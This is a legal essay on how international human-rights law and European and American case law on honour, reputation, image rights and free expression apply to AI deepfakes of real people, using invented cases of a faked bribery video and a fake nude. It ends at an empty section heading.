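# Honour, Reputation and Deepfakes: The Human-Rights Case for Regulating AI Fakes of Real People

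## Honour, reputation and the human-rights rules on limiting speech

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording of an identifiable real person that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The main human-rights treaties require states to protect people against unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation. They also require states to respect freedom of expression, which extends to pictures and to material that many people find offensive. A government that restricts deepfakes relies on the first duty, or on a related one such as protecting privacy or dignity, and must justify the restriction under the second. The basic texts date from between 1948 and 2000 and don't mention AI, so lawyers have to apply their general wording to deepfakes.

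The meaning of "deepfake" has widened. *Fakes and Deepfakes* (2022), a note in the *Alabama Law Review*, used the word only for media in which one person's likeness replaces another's in an existing picture or video, and used "fakes" for footage that someone has edited, staged or taken out of context. Current image generators do not need an existing video, so the wider definition is now the useful one. For the rights at stake, the method of forgery matters less than who appears in the result and how viewers interpret it.

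In one invented case, a realistic video shows a local councillor accepting an envelope of cash from a property developer. The meeting never happened, but the video spreads through the town and many voters believe it. In another, someone uses an AI tool to turn a private person's holiday photograph into a nude and posts it in a group chat. The caption says the image is fake, and everyone who sees it knows that. The councillor has lost something that depends on what other people believe. The private person has not obviously lost the same thing, but it would be odd to say that nothing has happened to them.

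### What each fake injures

Reputation is what other people believe about a person, and Ardia (2010), in *Reputation in a Networked World*, argues that it therefore does not reside in the person at all. Simons (2024), in *Defamatory in Whose Eyes?*, similarly treats reputation as standing with some relevant audience, and distinguishes defamation, the legal wrong of injuring that standing, from insulting people, lying to them or causing them distress. The audience can be small. Ardia cites a 1929 New York judgment that found a statement defamatory although it could harm the plaintiff only among experts on Palestinian history and customs. So the councillor's video does its damage even if it fools only one ward, or only the party members who choose the candidates.

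Honour is a person's standing as someone owed respect, and degradation can injure it even when nobody believes the degrading material is true. German criminal law treats honour and reputation separately, as Oster (2020) explains in *Theories of reputation*. Sections 186 and 187 of the Criminal Code punish defamatory claims of fact about a third person that the speaker cannot prove or knows to be false. Section 185 punishes "insult", which the code does not define, and covers derogatory opinions and even abuse that only the victim hears. German scholars call the esteem of others a person's "outer honour" and self-esteem "inner honour". English and American defamation law protects only outer honour, because a claimant has to show that the statement reached somebody else.

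*The Social Foundations of Defamation Law* (1986), by the American legal scholar Robert Post, gives the standard account of what defamation law protects. Post found that the common law had never settled on one idea of reputation. Sometimes judges treat it as property that people build by their own effort, as a shopkeeper builds goodwill, so a falsehood that destroys it causes a loss that can be measured in money. Sometimes they treat it as honour, the regard that society attaches to a rank or role, so a slur on a lord offends against the social order that gives him his rank. Sometimes they treat it as dignity, the respect that members of a community owe one another under its rules of civility.

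Honour in Post's sense belongs to a society of ranks, and Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, considers it largely obsolete. The human-rights treaties treat honour as something everyone has, which is much closer to what Post calls dignity. According to Oster, German lawyers likewise derive reputation from honour and honour from human dignity, and they follow Kant in holding that a person has honour simply by being human and can neither earn nor lose it.

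With that adjustment, Post's scheme explains why the two cases feel so different. The councillor has mostly lost a kind of property, a good name built through years of work. A convincing correction would repair much of the damage, and money might cover some of the rest. Viewers of the nude come to believe nothing new about the person, so a correction would have nothing to correct. The injury is that the maker treated someone's body as raw material for other people's entertainment, in breach of the respect that people owe each other.

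Arbel doubts that dignity can be the basis of defamation law. Everyone has equal dignity and, at least on the usual definition, nobody can lose it, whereas a defamation claimant complains of having lost something. American courts therefore reject defamation claims that show injured dignity but no harm to reputation. This is a persuasive description of American defamation law, but for fake nudes it mainly suggests that defamation is the wrong legal tool.

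Arbel also argues that the appeal to dignity has helped to hide, and so prolong, the use of defamation law to enforce racial and sexist hierarchies. Something similar could happen with sexual images. A court that treats a fake nude as damage to reputation has to assume that viewers think less of a person for appearing naked, and it then gives that attitude some legal weight. A claim based on honour or dignity does not need that assumption.

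The choice of right also affects how far the law can limit speech. German constitutional law recognises personality rights covering a person's image, data, privacy and honour, which the state may weigh against competing interests. The state cannot weigh human dignity in this way, but few cases engage dignity because the threshold is high. Oster reports that the Federal Constitutional Court looks for debasement, stigmatisation, ostracism or vilification that goes beyond mere defamation. Many cases engage reputation, but it often gives way to competing interests.

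### The treaty texts side by side

International protections of honour and reputation have a common origin in Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which protects everyone from arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, and from "attacks upon his honour and reputation" (United Nations, 2026). The Declaration is not a treaty, but the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, turned most of its promises into binding law. Article 17 of the Covenant repeats the protections of Article 12 but covers only "unlawful" attacks on honour and reputation. The wording of the regional instruments varies more.

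| Text | What it protects | How it treats limits on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration (1948) | Art. 12: no "attacks upon his honour and reputation" | Art. 19 protects expression; Art. 29 allows limits set by law to secure the rights of others |
| European Convention (1950) | Art. 8: private and family life, home, correspondence | Art. 10(2): limits must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society; "the reputation or rights of others" is one permitted aim |
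| International Covenant (1966) | Art. 17: no "unlawful attacks on his honour and reputation" | Art. 19(3): limits need a basis in law and must be necessary; "the rights or reputations of others" is one permitted aim |
| American Convention (1969) | Art. 11: respect for honour, recognition of dignity, no "unlawful attacks on his honor or reputation"; Art. 14: right of reply | Art. 13: no prior censorship, with a narrow exception to protect children at public entertainments; liability after publication, to protect others' rights or reputations |
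| African Charter (1981) | Art. 5: dignity; no express right to privacy, honour or reputation | Art. 9: expression "within the law"; Art. 27: due regard to the rights of others |
| EU Charter (2000) | Art. 1: dignity; Art. 7: private life; Art. 8: personal data | Art. 11 protects expression; Art. 52: limits need a basis in law, must respect the essence of the right and must be proportionate |

Article 8 of the European Convention deliberately omits reputation. Oster notes that the states preparing the Convention deleted the words "nor to attacks upon his honour and reputation" from the draft. Reputation therefore appears only in Article 10(2), as a reason a state *may* restrict speech. This protects reputation less than a right would, since a right can also require the state to act. The European Court of Human Rights later closed much of this gap by reading reputation into "private life".

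The American Convention has the most helpful wording for a person depicted in a fake nude. It gives respect for honour its own paragraph, and it refers to attacks on "honour or reputation" where the Covenant says "honour and reputation", which makes it plain that an attack on honour alone is enough. It is also the strictest about how states may restrict speech. Outside the exception for children, a state may hold publishers liable after publication but may not censor in advance, so a rule requiring platforms to screen political videos before they are posted would first face a challenge under the Convention. The right of reply in Article 14 helps the councillor, who has a falsehood to correct, but not a person whose fake image nobody believed. Even the councillor may be unable to use it against a messaging app, because it applies to "legally regulated" media and the app might not count.

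The EU Charter mentions neither honour nor reputation, so an argument based on it has to rely on dignity, private life or personal data. It binds the EU's own institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. The African Charter omits privacy as well as honour and reputation, so a claimant would have to rely on the general right to dignity in Article 5. The separate African children's charter of 1990 expressly protects children's honour and reputation.

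### Attacks, and on whom

The phrase "right against targeted attacks" paraphrases the guarantee in Article 17. No treaty names such a right, and the phrase is safe to use only with that article's limits in mind.

The main guide to those limits is the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant and publishes "general comments" on how it reads each article. The comments are not themselves treaty law, but they carry a good deal of weight with courts and governments. The UN Human Rights Committee's *HRC General Comment No. 16* (1988) deals with Article 17, and its opening paragraph settles one point that matters a great deal for deepfakes: states must guarantee the right against attacks by private persons as well as by their own officials. (Lawyers call this a positive obligation, a duty to protect people against private wrongdoers.)

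The comment is brief on honour and reputation as such. Paragraph 11, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, obliges states to provide "adequate legislation", to make sure that everyone can protect themselves effectively against unlawful attacks, and to give victims an effective remedy against those responsible. States also have to report on how they do this. The paragraph leaves the form of the remedy open, so a state could provide a civil claim, a criminal offence, a regulator with power to order removal, or some mixture, as long as the remedy is effective for the victim. A right to sue an uploader whom nobody can trace would probably not meet that standard.

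Neither the Covenant nor the comment defines "attack". In ordinary language, the word suggests conduct directed at someone, and more than a passing slight. In an early decision, the Committee found an unlawful attack on the honour and reputation of Etienne Tshisekedi, an opposition politician in Zaire, after the authorities tried to have him declared insane even though medical reports contradicted the diagnosis. The attack consisted of presenting a false picture of him in official form. A deepfake similarly presents a false picture of a real person in photographic form, and anyone can make one.

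Article 17 protects people only from "unlawful" attacks on their honour and reputation. A newspaper that accurately reports that a councillor took a bribe will ruin the councillor's reputation, but the councillor has no complaint under Article 17 because truthful reporting is lawful. However, national parliaments cannot have sole power to decide which attacks are unlawful. If they did, a state could remove the article's protection by legalising every kind of smear, and the duty to provide adequate legislation would be meaningless.

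Article 17 also requires a victim, since it protects "his" honour and reputation, meaning those of a particular human being. It therefore does not cover a synthetic person who resembles nobody. The common law has a parallel rule. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter in an American torts textbook, lists as an element of the claim that the statement be about the plaintiff. In a deepfake, the face usually identifies the person, though a voice, a caption or a recognisable office could also do so.

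That leaves a lot of deceptive material outside Article 17, including material about groups. Waldron's *Dignity and Defamation* defends laws against group defamation, more often called hate speech, as a way of affirming the dignity of each member of society. His argument is serious, but it supports a different kind of law. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that "others" in Article 19(3) can mean people as members of a religious or ethnic community, so a state may sometimes restrict speech on their behalf. But this does not give the community a reputation of its own under Article 17.

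Institutions get even less protection, as the Committee tells states not to prohibit criticism of bodies such as the army or the administration. Companies are a harder case because, according to Oster, both the German courts and the European Court protect the reputation of trading corporations, which only the property view of reputation can explain. The Covenant also does not protect truth in general, and the Committee regards laws that penalise opinions about historical facts as incompatible with the Covenant. A state may have good grounds to act against a fake video of a flood that never happened, since it could cause panic, but reputation and honour are not among those grounds unless the video shows somebody.

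### What defamation law may and may not do

The right to freedom of expression limits how states can regulate deepfakes. In *General Comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee interprets Article 19 as covering images, audio-visual material and everything on the internet, including expression that people may find deeply offensive. The right therefore covers both invented fakes, and the state must justify restricting them. The Committee insists that "the relation between right and restriction" must not be reversed. People who build and use image tools also have rights. Romero-Moreno (2024) argues in *Generative AI and deepfakes* that the EU's own deepfake rules could infringe their privacy and free expression, but also calls for stricter treatment of tools intended for malicious deepfakes.

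The UN Human Rights Committee says defamation laws should include a defence of truth and a defence for criticism on subjects of public interest. Where the target is a public figure, states should consider not penalising people who published something untrue by mistake and without malice. The Committee also asks states to consider decriminalising defamation. If they keep it as a crime, they should use the criminal law only in the most serious cases, and imprisonment "is never an appropriate penalty".

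The two cases also differ under the Committee's condition that defamation laws should not apply to expression that is by its nature not "subject to verification". A court can find out whether the councillor took the money, but it cannot verify a nude captioned as fake, because the image makes no claim that could be true or false. A state that wants to prohibit the nude therefore has to rely on "rights" rather than "reputations" in the phrase "rights or reputations of others". The Committee confirms that these rights include those under Article 17, which covers privacy and honour as well as reputation. However, the safeguards written for defamation, above all the truth defence, do not apply to such a law, so legislators have to find other ways of keeping it narrow.

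### The three-part test

General Comment 34 allows a restriction on speech only if it passes three tests: it must be provided by law, serve one of the aims listed in Article 19(3), and be necessary and proportionate. Suppose a state makes it unlawful to publish a realistic fake recording of an identifiable person, knowing that it is fake, if it falsely shows misconduct and seriously harms that person's reputation. The councillor relies on this law against the maker of the video.

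A restriction on speech must first have a basis in law. The law must be accessible to the public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials "unfettered discretion" over what to restrict. The invented statute does reasonably well, since a person who fabricates a bribe can see that it applies. A ban on "harmful synthetic media", enforced at an election official's discretion, would fail this requirement whatever its purpose.

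The restriction must also serve an aim on Article 19(3)'s closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Protecting the councillor's reputation plainly qualifies. The state might also claim to be protecting voters, and the UN Human Rights Committee does accept the right to vote as a possible ground. But the Committee's example concerns speech that intimidates or coerces voters, and this video only deceives them, so reputation is the safer ground. Officials may apply a restriction only for the purpose the law gives it, so the councillor could not use this statute to get a genuine recording taken down.

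Most of the argument will be about necessity and proportionality. The Committee asks whether the measure can achieve its protective purpose, whether it is the least intrusive measure that might do so, and whether it is proportionate to the interest it protects. The state has to show the threat "in specific and individualized fashion", with a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the harm. Evidence that voters believed the video, or that the councillor's party dropped its candidate because of it, would meet this standard, but general alarm about AI would not.

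If the video has barely spread, a prominent label or correction may be enough, and the state should stop there. Once thousands of people have watched it without a label, an order to remove that particular video and a claim for damages against its maker look defensible. Prison does not look defensible, given what the Committee says about defamation. Nor does blocking the whole site that hosts the video, because online restrictions should generally be specific to content and the Committee rejects "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems". The Committee was writing about websites and other channels for distributing information, so it is less clear whether this also counts against a ban on an image-making tool, which makes content and need not distribute any.

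The councillor's public office counts against restricting the video. The Covenant places a particularly high value on uninhibited debate about public figures, and insulting a politician is not enough to justify a penalty. An invented bribe is more than an insult, so this gives the video's maker little protection. It gives more to the neighbours who shared the video in good faith, and a law that punished them along with the maker would probably fail the Covenant's test for limiting speech.

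Other tribunals might be more or less strict. The European Court gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", which is room for judgement when they balance one right against another. The Committee refuses to do this, so a measure could in principle be upheld by the European Court and fail before the Committee. Under the American Convention, timing would also matter, because an order that stopped the video before publication would look like prior censorship.

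The councillor might instead have taken a bribe from that developer on another evening, with no camera in the room. The footage would then be fabricated but the accusation true. A defamation law with a proper truth defence would probably not help the councillor, who had no claim to a reputation for honesty. American law treats altered quotations similarly. *Fakes and Deepfakes* recounts the Supreme Court's ruling in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* that changing a quotation without materially changing its meaning does no injury to reputation for which defamation law compensates. Many people would still find a forged recording objectionable, whatever its subject did. If the councillor does have a legitimate complaint about the video, it has to be about somebody else's use of the councillor's face and voice.

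## How courts judged fabricated and altered images before AI, 1988–2017

Between 2004 and 2009 the European Court of Human Rights established that states must protect reputation, although Article 8 of the European Convention does not mention it. In 2012 the Court set out criteria for weighing private life against free expression, and a European court would start from those criteria in a deepfake case today.

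Judges also ruled on fabricated and altered pictures of real people long before AI could make them. The most useful judgments concern a fake advertisement, a painted collage and a defaced magazine cover. Nobody could have mistaken these pictures for records of real events, and in two of the cases this was a large part of why the publisher won. Applying the results to deepfakes without looking at the courts' reasons is therefore risky.

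### How reputation became a Convention right

*Chauvy v. France* (2004) concerned a book that cast doubt on the record of two heroes of the French Resistance. French courts convicted its author and publisher of defamation, and the European Court found that the convictions did not violate the right to free expression. The Court accepted that Article 8 protects reputation as part of private life, but used this point only to help justify a restriction that France had already chosen to impose.

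In *Pfeifer v. Austria* (2007), a magazine had accused a journalist of belonging to a "hunting society" that drove a professor to suicide, and the Austrian courts found no defamation. The European Court held that Austria had breached Article 8 by failing to protect the journalist's reputation. It reasoned that reputation is part of a person's identity and psychological integrity, even when that person is criticised in a public debate.

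The European Court of Human Rights' *A. v. Norway* (2009) concerned newspaper reports that let readers identify a man and take him for the prime suspect in a murder case. The judges extended the reasoning in *Pfeifer* from reputation to honour. They also required that an attack reach "a certain level of gravity" and harm the person's enjoyment of private life, a threshold quoted in Inforrm's *Strasbourg case law defamation and balancing Articles 8 and 10* (2010). The Norwegian articles easily met it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law for the Council of Europe, the judges found the articles especially harmful to the man's "moral and psychological integrity".

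In *Karakó v. Hungary* (2009), decided less than three weeks later, another group of judges at the European Court of Human Rights questioned the whole development. During the 2002 Hungarian election, a political opponent had signed a flyer accusing László Karakó, a candidate for parliament, of regularly voting against the interests of his county. The Hungarian authorities refused to pursue a libel case, and all seven judges agreed that this did not breach Article 8.

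The judges distinguished reputation from personal integrity. Reputation depends on how other people rate someone, so a person may lose the esteem of society, "perhaps rightly so", but cannot lose their integrity in that way. The judges thought the European Court had recognised reputation as an independent right only "sporadically", mostly where an allegation was so offensive that it was bound to affect private life directly. Judge Danutė Jočienė agreed with the result but objected that *Chauvy* and *Pfeifer* had already settled the point.

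Jočienė's view prevailed in 2012, when the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, confirmed that Article 8 protects reputation against sufficiently serious attacks. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Protection of reputation* (2024) still gives this as the rule. The Grand Chamber also repeated an exception for people who lose their good name as a foreseeable result of their own conduct, such as committing a crime.

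The distinction in *Karakó* between integrity and reputation is still useful for deepfakes, because integrity, as the judges described it, does not depend on what anyone believes. Someone shown in a fake nude that is labelled as fake could complain of an attack on their integrity without claiming harm to their reputation.

### The balancing criteria

On 7 February 2012 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two German cases about the press. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2)*, Princess Caroline von Hannover and her husband complained that German courts had refused to ban two holiday photographs that magazines had obtained without the couple's knowledge. The Court ruled against them. In *Axel Springer v. Germany*, a newspaper publisher challenged injunctions against its reports of a television actor's arrest with cocaine at the Munich beer festival and his later conviction.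 The publisher won by twelve votes to five.

The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the criteria that the judges used. The table separates them and adds how each came out for the actor.

| Criterion | What a court asks | The actor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Debate of general interest | Does the publication add to public discussion, or only satisfy curiosity? | Criminal proceedings were of some general interest |
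| How well known the person is, and the subject of the report | Is this a public figure, and does the report concern a public role or private life? | He starred as a policeman in a popular series, so he was a public figure |
| Prior conduct | Has the person sought publicity? | He had discussed his private life in interviews |
| Method and truth | Did the publisher act in good faith and on an accurate factual basis? | A prosecutor had confirmed the story, and nobody disputed it |
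| Content, form and consequences | How does the publication present the person, how far did it spread, and what harm did it do? | It did not disparage him, and the government did not show serious consequences |
| Severity of the sanction | Is the penalty excessive, and could it deter other publishers? | The sanctions were lenient but could still deter the press |

For photographs, judges also look at how the photographer obtained them. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Right to the protection of one's image* (2023) records that the German courts had examined this in the von Hannover case. For a deepfake, the nearest equivalent would be where its maker got the source pictures and whether the person shown had agreed to their use.

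The European Court does not assign fixed weights to the criteria. If national judges have applied them properly, it needs "strong reasons" to replace their conclusion with its own. Five judges dissented in *Axel Springer* because they thought the majority had broken this rule and repeated the German courts' work. In theory, the same facts should also lead to the same result whether a publisher complains, relying on free expression, or a victim does, relying on private life.

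Public figures have to tolerate more criticism than private people. The usual reason is that they "inevitably and knowingly" expose themselves to scrutiny (*Kajganić v. Serbia*, 2024, cited in the European Court of Human Rights' *Right to private life protecting or limiting the role of "public watchdogs"*, 2025). This applies to anyone who has entered the public arena, not just politicians. The public also has an interest in reports about how powerful people use their power.

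Neither reason applies well to forged material. A person who stands for election accepts scrutiny of what they do, but an invented video shows nothing they did. The public interest in learning how politicians behave is, if anything, a reason to remove the video.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights uses a more open form of balancing. *Kimel v. Argentina* (2008) concerned a journalist, Eduardo Kimel, who wrote a book criticising a judge's investigation of a massacre during the dictatorship. Argentine courts gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence and ordered him to pay damages. The Inter-American Court asked how seriously the penalty harmed free expression, how important it was to protect the judge's honour, and whether that importance justified the harm. It found the penalty disproportionate because Kimel had expressed an opinion about a public official's work, and an opinion cannot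 be true or false.

In *Kimel*, the Inter-American judges did not rule out criminal penalties for defamation, but they found Argentina's offences too vague for criminal law. That finding is the part of the judgment that matters most for deepfakes. A criminal ban on "harmful synthetic media" would probably be too vague for the court, as it is under the Covenant.

### A parody advertisement: *Hustler v. Falwell*

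American courts give public figures much less protection. The leading judgment on fabricated material that nobody believes is the US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The drinks brand Campari had run advertisements in which celebrities discussed their "first time", meaning their first taste of Campari. In November 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody with the name and photograph of Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political commentator. In the invented interview, Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A small-print disclaimer at the bottom of the page said the parody was not to be taken seriously.

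Falwell sued for invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge dismissed the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing facts, but it awarded $200,000 in total for emotional distress.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, with Justice Kennedy taking no part. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a publication of this kind unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require spite. The Court had introduced the rule for libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), so that people could discuss public affairs without fearing that any factual mistake would ruin them.

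Chief Justice Rehnquist defended extending the rule to emotional distress mainly by pointing to political cartoons, which often work by hurting their subjects. He gave the example of Thomas Nast, whose drawings attacked the corrupt New York politician "Boss" Tweed. If jurors could award damages whenever they found a picture "outrageous", they could punish opinions or styles they disliked. Rehnquist admitted that the *Hustler* page was a "poor relation" of such cartoons and that public debate would probably lose little without it, but he doubted that anyone could state a principled test separating the two.

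Justice White agreed with the result but thought the actual malice rule had "little to do with this case", because the jury had found no assertion of fact. He had a point, because if a public figure must prove a false statement of fact, a lawsuit over a picture that contains no statement of fact will always fail, whatever the publisher knew or intended.

The same rule is a much weaker defence for someone who makes a deceptive deepfake. *Sullivan* protects publishers who make mistakes, but a person who fabricates a bribery video and presents it as real knows it is false. The councillor could probably prove actual malice against the maker, if anyone could find them, but not against neighbours who believed the video and passed it on. *Fakes and Deepfakes* suggests that American courts may also protect a fake that is consistent with what its subject has said before, though this would be more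 plausible for an invented speech than for an invented crime.

### Photographed heads on painted bodies: *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler*

The European Court of Human Rights' *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) comes closest to a sexual deepfake. In 1998 the Secession, a Vienna gallery, exhibited Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse*, which combined painted naked bodies in sexual positions with heads from enlarged newspaper photographs, some with black bars over the eyes. The people depicted included Mother Teresa, an Austrian cardinal and several Austrian Freedom Party politicians. One of the politicians, a member of parliament named Meischberger, sued the association that ran the gallery. By then a visitor had thrown red paint over the part of the painting that showed him.

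The claim relied on an Austrian law against displaying a person's image if doing so would injure their "legitimate interests". The first court ruled for the gallery, though it accepted that a painting like this could degrade someone whether or not it reflected reality. An appeal court reversed the ruling, awarded Meischberger about €1,450 and banned the association from exhibiting the painting again.

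By four votes to three, the European Court found that the ban violated free expression. The majority treated the painting as satire, since the bodies were exaggerated and everyone agreed that it did not claim to show reality. They thought the painting concerned Meischberger's public standing as a politician and could reasonably be seen as a counter-attack on a party that had strongly criticised Mühl. They also noted that the red paint covered his body, that more famous people surrounded him, and that the ban applied everywhere and forever.

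Part of the majority's reasoning is unconvincing. It counted Meischberger's obscurity against him, reasoning that viewers would mostly look at the other figures. European judges normally give less prominent people more protection. The majority's reason also would not help the maker of a deepfake that shows one person alone.

Judge Loucaides dissented because he thought a picture's effect on the observer matters more than the artist's purpose. He saw the painting as merely insulting, with no message. Judges Spielmann and Jebens were prepared to accept that it was satire but still thought it violated Meischberger's dignity. They worried that governments could use an abstract idea of human dignity to justify hasty limits on rights, so they relied on the "concrete" dignity of Meischberger himself, whose photograph Mühl had used in a humiliating montage.

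Spielmann and Jebens cited a 1987 decision in which the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to protect cartoons depicting a politician as a copulating pig. They also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who had imagined a magazine that "uses a computerized image to portray [a celebrity] naked". Barendt considered this an assault on dignity even if the magazine intended a parody. The two judges also argued that using Meischberger's photograph without his consent was itself a problem under Article 8.

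They describe the injury better than the majority does. The limits of their rule are less clear, because cruel political satire often humiliates its target on purpose. A court that adopted the rule would need a way to distinguish the pig cartoon from a drawing that uses equally ugly imagery to make a serious accusation.

European judges had already tolerated a composite of politicians' faces when its point was plainly political. In *Schüssel v. Austria* (2002), according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, Austria's deputy prime minister complained about stickers showing his face half covered by that of the right-wing politician Jörg Haider. The slogan accused them of sharing "a common face" on cuts to social security and education. The Court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

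### A defaced magazine cover: *Egill Einarsson*

In *Egill Einarsson v. Iceland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of the man in the altered picture. Einarsson was a well-known Icelandic media personality with provocative views about women. Two women had accused him of sexual offences, and prosecutors dropped both cases for lack of evidence, the second on 15 November 2012. A week later, a magazine put him on its cover and printed an interview in which he said the accusations were false. The same day, a man whom the judgment calls X copied the cover, drew an upside-down cross on Einarsson's forehead and wrote "loser" across his face. X then posted the image on Instagram with the caption "Fuck you rapist bastard". X apparently thought only his followers could see it, but the account was open to all users.

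The Icelandic courts treated the caption as abuse in a "ruthless public debate" that Einarsson had started. They considered it a value judgment, which nobody can prove true or false, rather than a factual claim that he had committed rape. One of the three Supreme Court judges disagreed.

The European Court found by five votes to two that Iceland had breached Article 8. It accepted that Einarsson was a public figure and that the accusations were a matter of general interest. But "rapist" is a factual word, and the prosecutors had dropped the second case only a week earlier. The Icelandic judges had not explained why the context turned the word into a value judgment, or identified the basis in fact that even a value judgment needs. The European Court awarded Einarsson legal costs but nothing for the damage to his reputation.

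Judge Lemmens dissented. He argued that by drawing a cross and writing "loser" on the photograph, X had made it plain that he was reacting to the interview, and that in that context "rapist" could reasonably be read as a swear word. Judge Mourou-Vikström thought that Einarsson's own statements about women and sexual violence had changed where the line between fact and opinion lay. Both dissenters considered the Icelandic judges better placed to decide what the words meant.

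May (2018), in *Einarsson v Iceland*, warns that the judgment has worrying implications for discussion of rape allegations. This seems a fair concern, because prosecutors may drop a true accusation when the evidence is weak, and people who believe the complainant will want to say so. In a second case in 2018, the European Court gave national judges more discretion over remedies. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court found no breach where the Icelandic courts had declared statements about Einarsson void but rejected some of his other claims.

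### Control over one's image

None of these majorities had to decide whether using somebody's picture without consent is a wrong in itself. *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009) came much closer to that question. A photographer at a private clinic took pictures of a newborn baby without asking the parents, and the clinic refused to hand over the negatives. The pictures were neither published nor embarrassing. The European Court still found a breach of Article 8, because a person's control over their image includes whether someone else may take and keep a photograph of them.

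The Grand Chamber later used the same idea in *Von Hannover (no. 2)*. In a passage that the European Court of Human Rights quotes in its factsheet, the judges called a person's image "one of the chief attributes of his or her personality". They said the right to protect it is mainly the right to control its use, including by refusing publication.

This reasoning suits deepfakes because it requires neither a falsehood nor a believing audience, but it has limits. The clinic had photographed a real baby, whereas a deepfake's maker may never go near the person and may work from pictures the person posted online. Spielmann and Jebens would probably have seen little difference, given what they said about Mühl's use of a newspaper photograph, but they were in the minority. And if consent were always necessary, the Schüssel stickers would have been unlawful. Control over one's image gives a person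 a claim under Article 8, which a court must weigh against free expression.

### What changes when the picture looks real

The publishers in *Falwell* and *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler* benefited because nobody could take the material literally. A photorealistic video lacks this protection unless something around it makes clear that it is fake. A caption may do so for the first viewers, but it can disappear as soon as someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. Judge Loucaides's focus on the observer seems harsh when applied to a painting in a gallery, but much more sensible when applied to such a video. A court would need to consider what people saw when the video reached them.

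The distinction between fact and opinion in *Egill Einarsson* works better for deepfakes than it did for the magazine cover. Because the alterations to the cover were visible, Lemmens could argue that X was expressing an opinion. If nobody can see the alteration, the picture appears to record an event, and whether that event happened is a question of fact. A realistic fake video of a bribe is therefore much the same kind of claim as the word "rapist", but it also looks like proof.

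The European Court's objection to the ban on Mühl's painting concerns only the remedy, but it also applies to realistic images. A court may have good reason to order the removal of a forged video but go too far if it bans every showing. Journalists might need to broadcast an extract to explain that the video is fake, and a historian might want to reproduce it after the councillor has retired.

### The councillor's video under the European criteria

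The councillor's complaint would easily reach the threshold from *A. v. Norway*. The video accuses a named person of a crime, and many voters believe it. The exception for people who damage their own reputations does not apply, because the councillor never took the money.

Two of the criteria help the maker, because corruption in planning decisions is a matter of general interest and a councillor is a public figure who must put up with harsh criticism. But Einarsson won even though both points counted against him. Prior conduct would matter only marginally, for instance if the councillor had campaigned on personal honesty or accused rivals of taking bribes. That might justify close scrutiny of the councillor's record, but not inventing evidence.

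The criterion of method and truth counts most against the maker, who created the false evidence rather than misreading a document or trusting an unreliable source. The form and consequences of the video also count heavily in the councillor's favour, since it looks genuine and has spread widely. The European Court repeated in *Egill Einarsson* that online material poses a greater risk to private life than the press does.

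National courts could therefore award damages and order the video's removal without violating free expression. If they gave the councillor no remedy, they would probably violate Article 8, but they would have some choice about its form. In a 2007 case that the European Court of Human Rights describes in its factsheet, French courts ordered *Paris Match* to state that it had published a photograph of a murdered official without his family's consent. The European Court accepted the order, which restricted the magazine less than the other available sanctions. A similar notice might be enough for a news site that had shown the video in good faith.

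If the video were an obvious parody, such as one showing the councillor singing a love song to a sack of cash, the maker would probably win. Viewers would understand it as comment on the councillor's closeness to developers, and the European Court examines restrictions on satire "with particular care". The councillor's best argument would be that even an opinion needs some factual basis. That might succeed if the song accused the councillor of taking a specific bribe, but general mockery of a politician's friendships should be safe. In the United States, *Falwell* would defeat a claim for emotional distress.

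Suppose the video is realistic again, but the person taking the envelope is the councillor's brother, a plumber who has never held office. The case against the maker becomes stronger, because European courts give private individuals more protection and the brother has not invited scrutiny of his conduct. The maker could still argue that a video about corruption belongs to a debate of general interest, but this would not make up for the forgery. American law would also be more favourable to the brother than to the councillor, since a private person can usually recover for actual damage from defamation by proving carelessness rather than actual malice.

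Sexual content also weakens the maker's position. Suppose the video appears to show the councillor having sex with the developer, and viewers believe it. A secret relationship between them might be of public interest because of the conflict it would create, but explicit footage would add almost nothing to that debate. In *MGN v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court accepted that a newspaper could report a model's treatment for drug addiction but did not need secretly taken photographs from near the meeting place. The argument against explicit footage of a relationship that never existed is stronger than the argument against those photographs.

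The hardest version is an equally realistic sex video that is clearly labelled as fake. The councillor could no longer complain that it deceives anyone, and would have to rely on honour, integrity or control over their own image. Most of the majority's reasons in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler* would not help the maker, because the body would not look painted, no crowd of celebrities would draw attention away from it, and the video might have nothing to do with the councillor's public role. The councillor would probably win in Strasbourg, although by 2017 only dissenting judges had fully worked out the reasoning for such a case.

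In the United States, the label would mean that the video made no false statement of fact, which *Falwell* requires public figures to prove. The councillor would have to argue that *Falwell* protects debate about public affairs and that this video contributes nothing to it. *Fakes and Deepfakes* offers some support for this argument, since the Supreme Court gives weaker protection to speech about purely private matters and held in *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004) that a sexually explicit videotape was not a matter of public concern. But *Roe* involved a police officer who had sold videos of himself, so it did not settle how the law treats videos that someone else fabricates.

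## Why a fake can wrong a person even when nobody believes it, 2017–2026

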